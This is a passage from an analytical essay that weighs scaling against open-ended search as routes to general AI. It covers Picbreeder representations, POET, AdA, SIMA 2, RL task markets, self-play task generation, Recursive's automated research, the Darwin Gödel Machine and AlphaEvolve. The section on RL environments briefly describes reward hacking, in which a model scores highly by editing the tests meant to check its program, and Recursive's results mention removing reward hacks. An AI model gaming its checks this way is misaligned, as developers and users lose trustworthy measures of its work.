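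The formula assumes that nobody notices or repairs a mistake. Ding and Wang leave second attempts out of their calculation for simplicity, though they argue elsewhere that retries help but don't solve the problem. The formula can also be used to argue for scaling, because small improvements in reliability at each step greatly raise the success rate on long tasks. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes a hundred steps 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable completes them 90% of the time.

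### Limits on the way to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues wrote *From AGI to ASI* about progress beyond human level, but most of the obstacles they discuss could also stop scaling earlier. They thought that progress might continue without major blockers until at least 2030, and that it might "equally" reach the natural limits of current methods by then. Ding and Wang summarise the obstacles, and for each of them the scaling side has an answer:

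| Obstacle | Why it might stop scaling | How a defender would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run out of good human text | Models generate new data by acting and checking the results |
| Cost | Training runs become too expensive | Hardware and algorithms keep getting cheaper even if budgets stop growing |
| Limits of the paradigm | Today's networks can't acquire some abilities at any size | Earlier limits of this kind disappeared with scale |
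| Diminishing returns in research | New ideas become harder to find | More researchers, and AI models themselves, look for them |
| Abstraction barrier | A model that imitates people inherits their concepts and can't go beyond them | Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, including ideas no person had |
| Embodied bottleneck | Physical experiments set the pace of improvement | This slows every route to general AI, including AI-GAs |
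| Deliberate slowdown | Governments or companies hold back | This affects the date and not whether the method works |

The data wall is the easiest to quantify. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of twenty tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × (1.5 × 10¹³) × (3 × 10¹⁴), or 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 54 times the earlier example of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With the fourfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues report, training runs would reach that size in about three years. Developers may run short of text sooner, because they often train smaller models on far more than twenty tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to use.

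The worry about running out of data is realistic for pretraining on text, and Sutskever made much the same point in 2024 when he compared data to fossil fuel. Progress could continue, since companies can repeat good data a few times or add other kinds, but their scaling would no longer follow the 2022 law. They would depend more on reinforcement learning and therefore on a supply of good tasks.

Ding and Wang think AI training is short of external confirmation that text is true, rather than text itself, which models can produce in any quantity. They argue that more compute makes better use of such confirmation but doesn't provide any. They recommend training agents on commercial supply platforms, where a cleared payment or a delivered shipment can provide it. Both work for Alibaba, which runs such platforms, so they have an interest in the recommendation. Their general point is still sound,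 and it helps explain why progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming. Their strongest claim is that the available feedback limits what compute alone can achieve. They support this with simplified formulas but have not yet tested it.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The objection most closely connected to open-ended search concerns what happens inside a network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) suggested that ordinary training may produce networks that give excellent answers but are badly organised internally. Clune, Lehman and Stanley had spent years promoting open-ended search. The paper calls this poor organisation fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, such as separate ways of adding for different kinds of object.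 It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, so that changing a person's hair colour in a picture also changes the trees behind them. In the ideal, a unified factored representation, the network stores each idea once and keeps separate ideas apart.

Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors saw fifteen images, chose the ones they liked as parents, and got a new set of slightly altered offspring. A small neural network generated each image by computing each pixel's colour from its position. The visitors had no fixed goal and followed whatever looked interesting, and over many generations they found images of butterflies, apples and a skull.

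Kumar and colleagues compared the skull network with one trained in the ordinary way:

1. They converted the evolved network into a standard layered form that computes exactly the same image.
2. They took the same layered architecture, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.
3. The two networks then drew effectively identical skulls.
4. They displayed the activity of every unit in both networks as an image of its own. This is possible because the network's inputs are simply the points of a picture.
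5. They changed individual weights by various amounts and watched what happened to the skull.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight could open the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. The network trained by gradient descent had irregular patterns, with no clear symmetry until the final layer, and changing its weights only distorted the picture.

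Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery explains the difference. Picbreeder's users found symmetry long before they found a skull, and every later image in that line inherited it. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted directly to the finished picture and learned its two sides separately. In an earlier experiment that supports this explanation, researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce its images as fixed targets, without people choosing the images that interested them. The resulting networks were more bloated than the originals, so the absence of a fixed goal may have mattered more than the use of evolution.

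The result is vivid, but it comes from a very small experiment. Each network draws a single image, and the paper analyses only three examples from Picbreeder in depth. People chose the images in Picbreeder, and people like symmetry, so human taste may explain the evolved networks' tidiness as much as open-endedness does. Drawing only one skull also doesn't particularly require a network to represent symmetry. Kumar and colleagues raise this point themselves and ask what would happen with trillions of skulls. They don't claim that Picbreeder's method is better than ordinary training, or that gradient descent must always have this fault.

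### Looking for the same fault in large models

Kumar and colleagues offer mostly indirect evidence about language models. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but it got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025 OpenAI's image generator could draw a man with an extra thumb but failed to draw an ape with one. Kumar and colleagues infer that the model had learned how to add a thumb but could not apply this outside the usual context.

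These examples are suggestive at best, because they involve very few trials and the model may simply have seen far more human hands than ape hands. The hypothesis may also be impossible to disprove, since Kumar and colleagues point out that a model may stop making such mistakes and still be disorganised inside. That is true of the skull, but it means that the hypothesis can only be tested by looking inside a large model. They cite some work of this kind, including a finding by Anthropic's researchers that when Claude adds 36 and 59, it relies partly on rough rules about numbers near 40 and near 50. A defender of scaling could reply that people also estimate a sum before working it out, and that a mixture of methods isn't necessarily a defect.

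The defender also has experimental evidence. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict sequences generated by five hidden processes running side by side. Each step combined all five outputs into a single token, so nothing in the data showed that there were five. A network would need 242 dimensions to track every combination of hidden states, but only 10 to track each process separately. During ordinary training, the models' activity collapsed to about 10 dimensions. At first, they tended toward the separated form even when it made their predictions slightly worse.

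This result undermines the idea that gradient descent naturally entangles separate processes, at least for transformers on artificial data. But it addresses only half of the hypothesis. The experiment tested whether a model keeps five processes apart, which Kumar and colleagues call factoring, but not whether a model that needs one process in many contexts will learn it once or many times.

Two papers from November 2026 continue the argument. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether networks with such representations forget less. They took networks that had learned a whole pattern, retrained them on a variation using only part of the input, trained them back, and repeated this many times. With the V-shaped graph of y = |x|, for example, they retrained only on the right-hand side and then checked the left. A network built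 by hand to represent the symmetry can steepen both arms by changing one weight. Networks trained in the ordinary way forgot much more of the left-hand side than the hand-built network did. On Picbreeder images, they also forgot much more than evolved networks did.

If this carried over to large models, it would strengthen the case that they need a different kind of training, because continual learning is one of their worst weaknesses. But the tidy networks kept their advantage only when the new material suited their existing organisation and didn't depart from it too far. The experiments also used only simple curves and small images.

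The other paper, *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), weakens the case for open-ended search by showing that gradient descent can produce more regular representations. The method trains a second, small network to compress the main network's activity, and penalises the main network when its activity is hard to compress. This encourages regular patterns, because they compress well. On the Picbreeder butterfly, the resulting networks had units that respected the butterfly's symmetry much better, though not from every random starting point.

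They also tried it on a two-layer transformer that had to learn division modulo 97, which has 9,312 possible problems. Trained on half of them, such a model first memorises the answers and only much later learns the general rule. With the usual remedy, which gradually shrinks the weights, the typical model learned the rule after 98,000 training steps. Adding the best version of the new penalty reduced this to 8,000. These figures leave out the extra compute for the second network, and the best version needs a fixed place for every possible problem, which is impossible for language.

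Lehman and Stanley are also among the paper's authors. Sheppard and colleagues write that the 2025 work hinted that open-ended search might be necessary for good representations, but that their own results suggest a well-chosen penalty may be enough. The obvious next test would be to train a language model with such a penalty. If the model learned more from less data, the objection about representations would be correct about a flaw in today's training, but the remedy would be another hand-designed component in the pipeline.

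## Where training tasks come from

Reinforcement learning stops helping once a model has learned what it can from a set of problems, so developers constantly need new ones. Clune expected machines to create these too, and he predicted that his third pillar, generating learning environments, would lead to more historic discoveries than the other two. He claimed first that learned generation will beat writing tasks by hand, and second that, for a goal as distant as general AI, the generator should be open-ended rather than aimed at a chosen test. Most of the published evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows laboratories acting on the first claim and ignoring the second.

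### How a score can mislead a search

Scoring a learner on a distant goal may give it no useful feedback early on, as in Clune's example of giving bacteria IQ tests. Worse, the score may rise along a path that never reaches the goal, a problem researchers call deception.

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) demonstrated deception using simulated robots in mazes. One search rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit. In the harder of two mazes, the corridors toward the exit are dead ends and the real route first leads away from it, so this search kept breeding robots that drove into a dead end. It solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, compared with 4 when robots were chosen at random. Novelty search, which rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new regardless of where the exit was, solved it in 39.

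Stanley and Lehman's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) extended this argument to technology and art. It argued that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal rarely resemble the goal, so nobody can recognise them by their similarity to it. Clune's example is the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. Rewarding engineers for heating food slightly faster each year would probably have produced better stoves rather than microwave ovens.

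The maze result depends on the maze having walls, because a search for novelty needs a space in which most new things are useful. When Lehman and Stanley opened part of the outer wall, the robots could keep finding new places in the empty space outside, and novelty search rarely found the exit either.

People have achieved many ambitious goals by aiming at them, including the Moon landing and the eradication of smallpox. Stanley and Lehman reply that such projects succeed when the necessary stepping stones are already in place. When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, rockets had already carried people into space. This is plausible, but their reply can be made to fit almost any outcome, because it is hard to judge how far away a goal is until someone has reached it. Aiming at a goal also doesn't mean chasing a simple score. NASA practised docking spacecraft in Earth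 orbit before attempting a landing, although this brought nobody physically closer to the Moon. The stepping-stone argument is therefore strong against an automatic search that rewards every small gain, but weaker against people who understand a problem well enough to plan an indirect route.

Even Clune saw a use for targets that are close, so the case for open-ended generation depends on how far today's models are from general AI. A test may be very useful for measuring a model that already passes half of it, even if it would be useless for measuring bacteria.

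### POET's obstacle courses

Clune and his colleagues took a first step toward the third pillar with POET, their generator of obstacle courses. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, started with flat ground and one untrained walking robot. The program then repeated four steps:

1. Mutate: once a walker scores at least 200 on its course, the program may copy the course and change it at random, for example by widening the gaps.
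2. Filter: it tries a walker on each new course and keeps the course only if the score is between 50 and 300. A lower score means that the course is too hard for now, and a higher one that it is too easy. The program gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones.
3. Optimise: each course has its own walker, controlled by a small neural network. The program tries 512 slightly different versions of the network's weights and moves the weights toward the versions that scored well.
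4. Transfer: at intervals, the program tries walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident walker, it takes the resident's place.

POET keeps up to 20 courses active and drops the oldest to make room. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

Wang and colleagues then took courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each one with the same optimiser:

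| Course | Best score in five direct attempts (230 needed) |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large steps | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |

The directly trained walkers learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, because that avoided the penalty for falling. This is another case of deception, because standing still scores better than the failed jumps a walker must make before it can learn to jump.

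Wang and colleagues did better with a conventional curriculum, training a single walker on courses that became steadily more like the target. The walker often solved the easiest of three groups of target courses but fell well short on the other two. Without transfers, POET solved none of the hardest courses. Transfers sometimes helped in unexpected ways. One walker had learned to cross flat ground without fully standing up. A copy of it on a course with stumps had to learn to stand and jump, and POET later moved that copy back to the flat ground. After further training there, the copy scored 349, compared with 309 for the original gait after the same amount of training.

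However, the comparison favours POET in two ways. Every target was a course that POET had already solved, so the test left out any course on which it had failed. Wang and colleagues also gave the curriculum only as many optimisation steps as POET had spent on the target course and its direct ancestors, although POET had to train on many other courses to find those ancestors. Each POET run used 256 processor cores for about ten days. A stricter test would let someone else choose the courses and give both methods the same total compute. POET might well lose that test, because Wang and colleagues admit that POET can't guarantee reaching any particular target. *Enhanced POET* (2020) also describes the original system as still struggling to balance creativity and optimisation.

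### AdA's 25 billion tasks

POET trains a specialist for each course. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's AdA, a single agent that has to cope with tasks it has never seen. The tasks take place in XLand, a simulated 3D world with coloured objects and rules that may be hidden. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube may appear. If the rule is hidden, an agent that needs a purple cube has to discover it by experiment.

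DeepMind combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to get a pool of 25 billion training tasks, out of more than 10⁴⁰ possible ones. Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to learn much from, so the best method kept an archive of the tasks on which the agent seemed to have the most room for improvement. An agent trained on tasks from this archive did much better than one trained on random tasks. The selected tasks became more complex as the agent improved, although the selection method didn't explicitly favour complexity. Agents trained on the full 25 billion tasks also did better on unfamiliar tasks than agents of the same size trained on 200 million.

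AdA learned about as quickly as people on 30 hand-written test tasks, but it failed at a few that people could solve. One of these required using one object to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand.

The number of training tasks is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them. Hughes and colleagues report that AdA plateaued after about a month of training, and running out of tasks can't explain this. The main single-agent run lasted 100 billion steps, and one attempt at a task takes at least 75 steps, so AdA made at most 1.3 billion attempts and saw no more than about 5% of its pool. If the plateau occurred in a run of roughly this length, the other 95% presumably offered little that was different in kind.

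AdA shows that selecting tasks automatically helps a great deal. It is weaker evidence that a machine can learn to generate tasks, because only the selection adapted to the agent. The tasks were drawn at random from a language of goals and rules that people had written.

### SIMA 2 in generated worlds

If a neural network can generate the whole world, nobody has to write a language of rules for it. Genie 3, another Google DeepMind system, turns a text description into a scene that a user can explore with a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (2025), which Clune co-wrote, describes Genie as the universal world model needed for his idea of a Darwin Complete environment. It also reports a preliminary experiment in which an agent learned inside Genie's worlds.

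The agent SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini model that watches the screen and controls the keyboard and mouse. So that it could improve without human demonstrations, one Gemini model generated tasks and another scored videos of its attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts.

The team first tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never played. On a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire, the agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter. After several rounds of training, it passed the threshold for success on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. When Gemini also chose the tasks, the agent learned to use the game's unusual crafting menu and eventually built a shelter within an hour, much further than the original agent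 got.

In the Genie experiment, SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of a separate set of tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

This is the closest published experiment to what Clune described, but it is small. Most of the tasks involved finding the way to an object. The same kind of Gemini model provided the training scores and measured the improvement, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do what Gemini scores highly. The experiment also had no comparison group that spent the same compute on tasks written by people. Calling Genie universal goes too far, because a generator of explorable scenes doesn't obviously produce tasks like running a company for a year or writing a proof that has to be correct in every line.

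Most of SIMA 2's ability also came from people. Its gameplay data consisted mostly of recordings of human players. For its main reinforcement learning phase, paid participants explored a game from a random starting point and suggested tasks, and the team removed those that a human could not finish in time. Without this training, Gemini Pro completed only 7.0% of the tasks in the training games. Generated tasks improved an agent that was already competent because of human data.

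### What laboratories use for language models

Developers of language models write training tasks, convert existing material into tasks and have models generate them. The largest American laboratories publish little about how much they rely on each source, but plenty of evidence shows that they buy tasks from people. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on ‘environments’ to train AI agents* (2025) cited a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. Such an environment might be a copy of a shopping website, with a program that checks whether the agent ordered the right item.

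*An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, published by Epoch AI in January 2026, drew on interviews with people who build and buy such environments. Interviewees put the price of a typical task at a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, a million tasks would cost $1 billion. Interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the work, for example by editing the test meant to check its program. Someone has to find and close these loopholes, which makes good tasks expensive even when they are easy to think of.

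The Chinese company DeepSeek has been more open. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists the tasks it used to train the model to act as an agent:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Environment | Questions or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Generated by models |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from existing material |
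| General tool use | 4,417 | Generated by models | Generated by models |

Programmers had in effect written the software tasks years earlier, without meaning to, by reporting and fixing faults on GitHub, a website where they store code. DeepSeek found reports of faults that someone had already fixed, restored the software to its state before the repair, and used tests to check whether the model could repair it too.

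For general tool use, a model created the tasks almost entirely on its own. Given a category such as travel planning, it collected data, wrote the software tools an agent would need, and proposed a task with a program to check the answer. It then made the task harder in stages. A typical result is a task to plan a three-day trip on a limited budget without repeating a restaurant, which is hard to do but easy to check. DeepSeek kept a task only if its model succeeded at least once in 100 attempts.

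Models therefore wrote about 64% of the tasks, but only about 5% took place in environments that models had also built. DeepSeek reported that training only on these generated tool-use tasks improved an early version of the model on several outside tests of tool use, while training only on software and search tasks did not. This is good evidence that generated environments can teach skills that other tasks don't. It doesn't show that they are better than human-made ones, because DeepSeek did not compare them with similar environments made by people. The proportions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may be very different.

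### Models that set their own tasks

DeepSeek's generator followed a procedure that people had designed. Some researchers have gone further and trained the model to set better tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a single model write small Python puzzles and then solve them. Each puzzle gives the solver two of three things, a program, its input and its output, and the solver has to find the third. For example, if the program doubles the numbers in a list and adds them up, and the output is 12, the solver might answer with the list 1, 2, 3. Running the program shows whether the answer is right.

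The model earns a reward for setting a puzzle as well as for solving one. If it solves a puzzle in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the reward for having set it is:

- 1 − *p*, if *p* is between 0 and 1
- 0, if *p* is exactly 0 or 1

A puzzle gets a reward of 0.875 if the model solves it once in eight attempts, and zero if the model never solves it. This reward serves the same purpose as POET's thresholds.

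Zhao and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter programming model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Training raised its average score on programming and mathematics tests by 10.2 points to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems people had selected. Larger models gained more. But in a separate experiment, a model trained only to solve puzzles, and not to set them, averaged just 1.4 points less than one trained to do both. Most of the benefit came from having a supply of checkable puzzles, and learning to set better ones added little.

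Huang and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *R-Zero*, for mathematics questions with no program to check the answers. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes questions, and another, the Solver, answers each one several times. If a fraction *p* of the answers agree with the most common one, the Challenger's reward is largely 1 − 2|*p* − ½|. This reward is highest when half the answers agree, since that suggests the Solver is unsure. The Solver then trains as if the most common answer were correct.

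Over three rounds of *R-Zero*, the average mathematics score of a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters rose from 49.2 to 54.7. The share of training answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, because the questions became harder and the Solver's majority answer was wrong more often, so the model trained increasingly on its own mistakes. Yu and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on *R-Zero*, wrote in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* that such unguided systems often plateau quickly or even get worse. They added a small number of human examples to guide the questions and scored three points higher in mathematics than *R-Zero*, matching a model trained on twenty times as much human data.

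The decline in R-Zero's answers fits Ding and Wang's prediction that systems trained on self-generated data will degenerate sooner than systems with real-world feedback. They recommend getting that feedback from commercial platforms, but in *Absolute Zero*, running a program was enough to keep the answers correct.

It is also unclear how much these models learned from the tasks they set. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points with correct rewards. Models from other families mostly did not benefit. The training may therefore have brought out abilities that Qwen models already had from pretraining. Consistent with this, a Llama model trained by the *Absolute Zero* method gained only 3.2 points.

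The best direct evidence for Clune's first claim comes from software. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave a model real programs and trained it both to break them and to repair them. When the model breaks a program, it must also supply tests that show the fault, and it earns the most reward for faults it can repair only occasionally. Its scores rose by 10.4 and 7.8 points on two benchmarks based on real software problems. Throughout training, it scored higher than a version trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests, a kind of comparison that the SIMA 2 experiment lacked. But the method relies on existing human-written programs and on tests that can settle whether a repair works, and few jobs offer both.

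### Generated tasks and chosen targets

Scaled training has begun to adopt the third pillar. In at least one major pipeline, models write a large share of the tasks, and automatic filters discard those the model being trained would learn nothing from. So far, though, the pipelines mostly generate tasks by a fixed procedure. DeepSeek's published method has no step in which the generator learns from how much its earlier tasks helped. *Absolute Zero* includes such a step, but it made little difference.

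These systems also aim mostly at targets that people choose. DeepSeek's staff set up a task generator to improve tool use. The SIMA 2 team told Gemini to concentrate on skills that help a player progress in ASKA, and showed it test results so that it could focus on the agent's weaknesses. This is the target-task approach, which Clune expected to work only when the target is close to what the agent can already do. The systems that set their own tasks have no such target, but each keeps to one format, either Python puzzles, short-answer mathematics questions or broken software. Like AdA, such a system may produce billions of tasks but run out of new kinds of task.

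Defenders of scaling can argue that developers only need to train models in short steps. They can pick a skill that models lack, generate tasks for it, train until the model has it and then pick another. Each target is close, so its score is unlikely to mislead. But people have to notice which skill is missing and find a way for a program or another model to score it. They have done this well for programming and mathematics. It is much harder for a skill such as judging which research question deserves ten years of work, because nobody can score the answer quickly. An open-ended generator would not remove that difficulty, since Clune never found a general way to decide which new environments are worth keeping. The usual substitute is to ask a language model, which depends on the model having learned that judgement from people.

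The market for human-written tasks provides a rough check on Clune's first claim. If generated tasks were already as good everywhere, a laboratory would have little reason to pay a banker $150 an hour. The banker can tell which errors in a financial model would cost a client money, which no test program can do. If laboratories stop buying such tasks while their models keep improving at the same jobs, that will be good evidence that machines can replace the people who wrote them. Testing Clune's second claim would require giving the same compute to an open-ended generator and one aimed at chosen skills, then comparing them on problems that neither set of designers had in mind. POET's comparison came closest to this, but it used only courses that POET had already solved.

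## What automated AI research shows

When Clune wrote his 2019 paper, no program could propose sensible changes to a whole training pipeline. Language models now can, and Recursive, a start-up that Clune and Rocktäschel helped found, is building a business on his idea. The company holds that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. It gives the same two arguments as the 2019 paper, from the history of machine learning and from evolution. But it now includes cultural as well as biological evolution, which suits a search that starts from models trained on human writing.

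Other people are pursuing a similar approach. According to *Beyond Superintelligence*, Jeff Dean, Quoc Le and two other prominent researchers left Google in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to use AI to improve the machinery that produces AI. Le co-wrote the best-known early paper on architecture search.

Recursive claims that AI can take over AI research and that open-ended search is the best way to organise it. A laboratory could accept the first claim and reject the second by giving each agent one line of work and keeping whatever scores best. Successful automated research is therefore evidence for open-ended search only if the same model does worse without it.

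### Recursive's first results

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), published on 11 June, describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses what it has learned to choose the next experiment. It follows many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. The company reported new records on three public benchmarks:

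| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model in five minutes | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed up 235 small programs that run on graphics chips | 0.699 | 0.754 |

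Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On the last benchmark, 1.0 is an estimate of the best possible score.

The NanoChat task comes from autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent edits a training program, trains for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the score improves. In *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, Bhavsar argues that the fixed time limit makes this rule trustworthy because every edit gets the same test. Dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had already worked together on the task. Recursive removed some minor reward hacks from their best solution, measured it over ten random seeds, and then beat it.

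In a second test, Recursive's system started from a plain transformer with a standard optimiser and improved it from 1.059 to 0.9344 bits per byte. This also beat the community's result, but by only 0.0028, about a tenth of the margin when it started from Karpathy's program. That program already contained good design decisions, so if the two searches were of similar length, much of the larger lead depended on human work. Recursive also warns that the underlying models may have already learned many published techniques, so the second test doesn't prove that the system rediscovered them.

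The NanoChat solution reached the quality of Karpathy's first overnight run about 1.3 times as fast as the community's best. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, a 1.3-fold gain equals log 1.3 ÷ log 3 = 0.24 years, or about three months of ordinary progress. The speedrun gain of 2.2 seconds equals about nine days. Both estimates assume the improvements would carry over to frontier models, which these benchmarks don't test.

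Recursive chose these tasks because they have clear scores and give quick feedback. One graphics processor can run 288 five-minute trials a day, so success on them doesn't show that the same loop could search frontier designs with a practical amount of compute.

Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS* (2026) quotes a bolder claim from Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, that the system had already outperformed years of human optimisation and that its advantage "will compound". The word "outperformed" needs care, because participants in the speedrun had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 80 seconds. Late gains are harder to find than early ones, but the system started from what those participants had learned.

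### A model built mostly by another system

In October 2026 Recursive released Flint, an AI model for programming that can run on a laptop. Flint has 40 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion for each token. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a small team of people and agents built it from scratch in under four months. The company's research system, the Eureka Machine, helped develop nearly every part, including the data, the training recipe and the software that runs the finished model.

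Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA que habría sido construido* (2026) describes some of the system's decisions:

- It started from a design with 35 billion parameters and tried different configurations until it found the one it expected to offer the best balance of speed and programming ability.
- It stored the weights of the output layer in only 4 bits each. Developers rarely do this, but the layer made up a large part of what Flint has to load for each token.
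- It added a training stage in which the compressed model learned from the more precise version. By Recursive's own tests, the final model scored only 0.7 points lower than the uncompressed one.

Recursive reported that Flint solves 74.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and 54.9% of those in Terminal-Bench 2.1. No outside laboratory has measured either score.

Flint is better evidence than the June benchmarks because the system worked on a whole model that people can use. But the listed decisions are variations on methods people had already invented. A skilled team with ordinary coding agents might have made similar choices, and the published account doesn't compare the system with such a team.

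Socher's own definition of recursive self-improvement is also stricter, requiring an AI to work on itself and automate the whole process of having, implementing and validating research ideas. In the interview *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, he said of asking an AI to improve some other system, "But that's not recursive self-improvement. That's just improvement." Flint is a small programming model, and Recursive has not reported that Flint powers the next Eureka Machine. Socher describes full recursive self-improvement as a goal the company has yet to reach.

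### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Smaller systems offer better evidence about what an archive contributes, because their designers have run them without one. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues, including Clune, let a coding agent rewrite its own program. The agent consisted of a fixed language model and the code that gave the model its tools and instructions. Each round went as follows:

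1. The search picked a parent from an archive of agents, which at first held only one.
2. A language model read the records of the parent's failures and proposed one improvement.
3. The parent made the change to a copy of its own code.
4. The search tested the new agent on programming problems and stored it if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent with success rate *a* and *n* working offspring was proportional to

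1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + *n*).

The first factor favours good agents and the second favours those the search has not yet explored. For example, an agent that solves 50% of its problems and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30% but has no offspring gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on a set of SWE-bench problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gave themselves more precise tools for editing files, made several attempts at a problem and chose the best, and kept notes on what had failed. The language model's weights never changed. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

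Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions. When the original agent made all the changes, so that improvements in the agents could not improve the modification step, the search reached about 39% on SWE-bench. Without the archive, so that each new agent descended from the latest one, it reached only about 23%. The second result is weaker evidence for open-ended search than it appears, because a search that always continues from its latest version cannot undo a harmful change. Even a very simple search would normally go back to its best version.

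*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) included a tougher comparison, with baselines that included SICA, a self-improving agent that builds on its best version so far. All three methods started from the same agent, which solved 24 of 60 SWE-bench problems. SICA reached 30, the Darwin Gödel Machine 32 and the new method 34. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the new method keeps an archive, but it scores an agent by how well its descendants do. It needed less than half the processor time of the Darwin Gödel Machine on these problems.

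The order of the three results favours archives, but chance could easily produce a difference of two or four problems out of 60. The saving in processor time is more convincing. These results suggest that self-modification produces real gains, and that most of them remain when the search keeps only its best agent.

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that applies a similar search to programs that solve a particular problem. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any candidate. The system picks a parent and some other good programs from its archive, includes them in a prompt, and has Gemini models propose a change to the parent. It runs the changed program and stores it with its score. The archive keeps separate populations and different kinds of solution so that one early success does not dominate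 the search.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

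AlphaEvolve also sped up a program used in training Gemini by 23%, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. A model thus helped speed up its successor's training, but the gain was small. If training efficiency triples every year, it improves by 1% in just over three days. Ten such improvements would reduce the training time by less than 10%.

Novikov and colleagues removed one component of their system at a time and tested it on two tasks, matrix multiplication and a problem about packing spheres. In the version without evolution, the models started from the original program every time, rather than from programs the search had found. This version, which is repeated sampling, did clearly worse than the full system, as did a version that used only a small language model. Both the evolutionary search and the quality of the models therefore mattered on these tasks.

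### When a search beats repeated sampling

A simple calculation shows why evolutionary search might help on some problems and not on others. Suppose a solution requires *k* separate improvements and a model finds each one with probability *q* per attempt. If the model always starts from the original program, it must find all of them in a single attempt, which takes about 1/*q*^*k* attempts. If each improvement raises the score, a search that keeps its best program can find them one after another, in about *k*/*q* attempts. With *q* = 1/20 and three improvements, repeated sampling takes about 8,000 attempts and the evolutionary search takes about 60.

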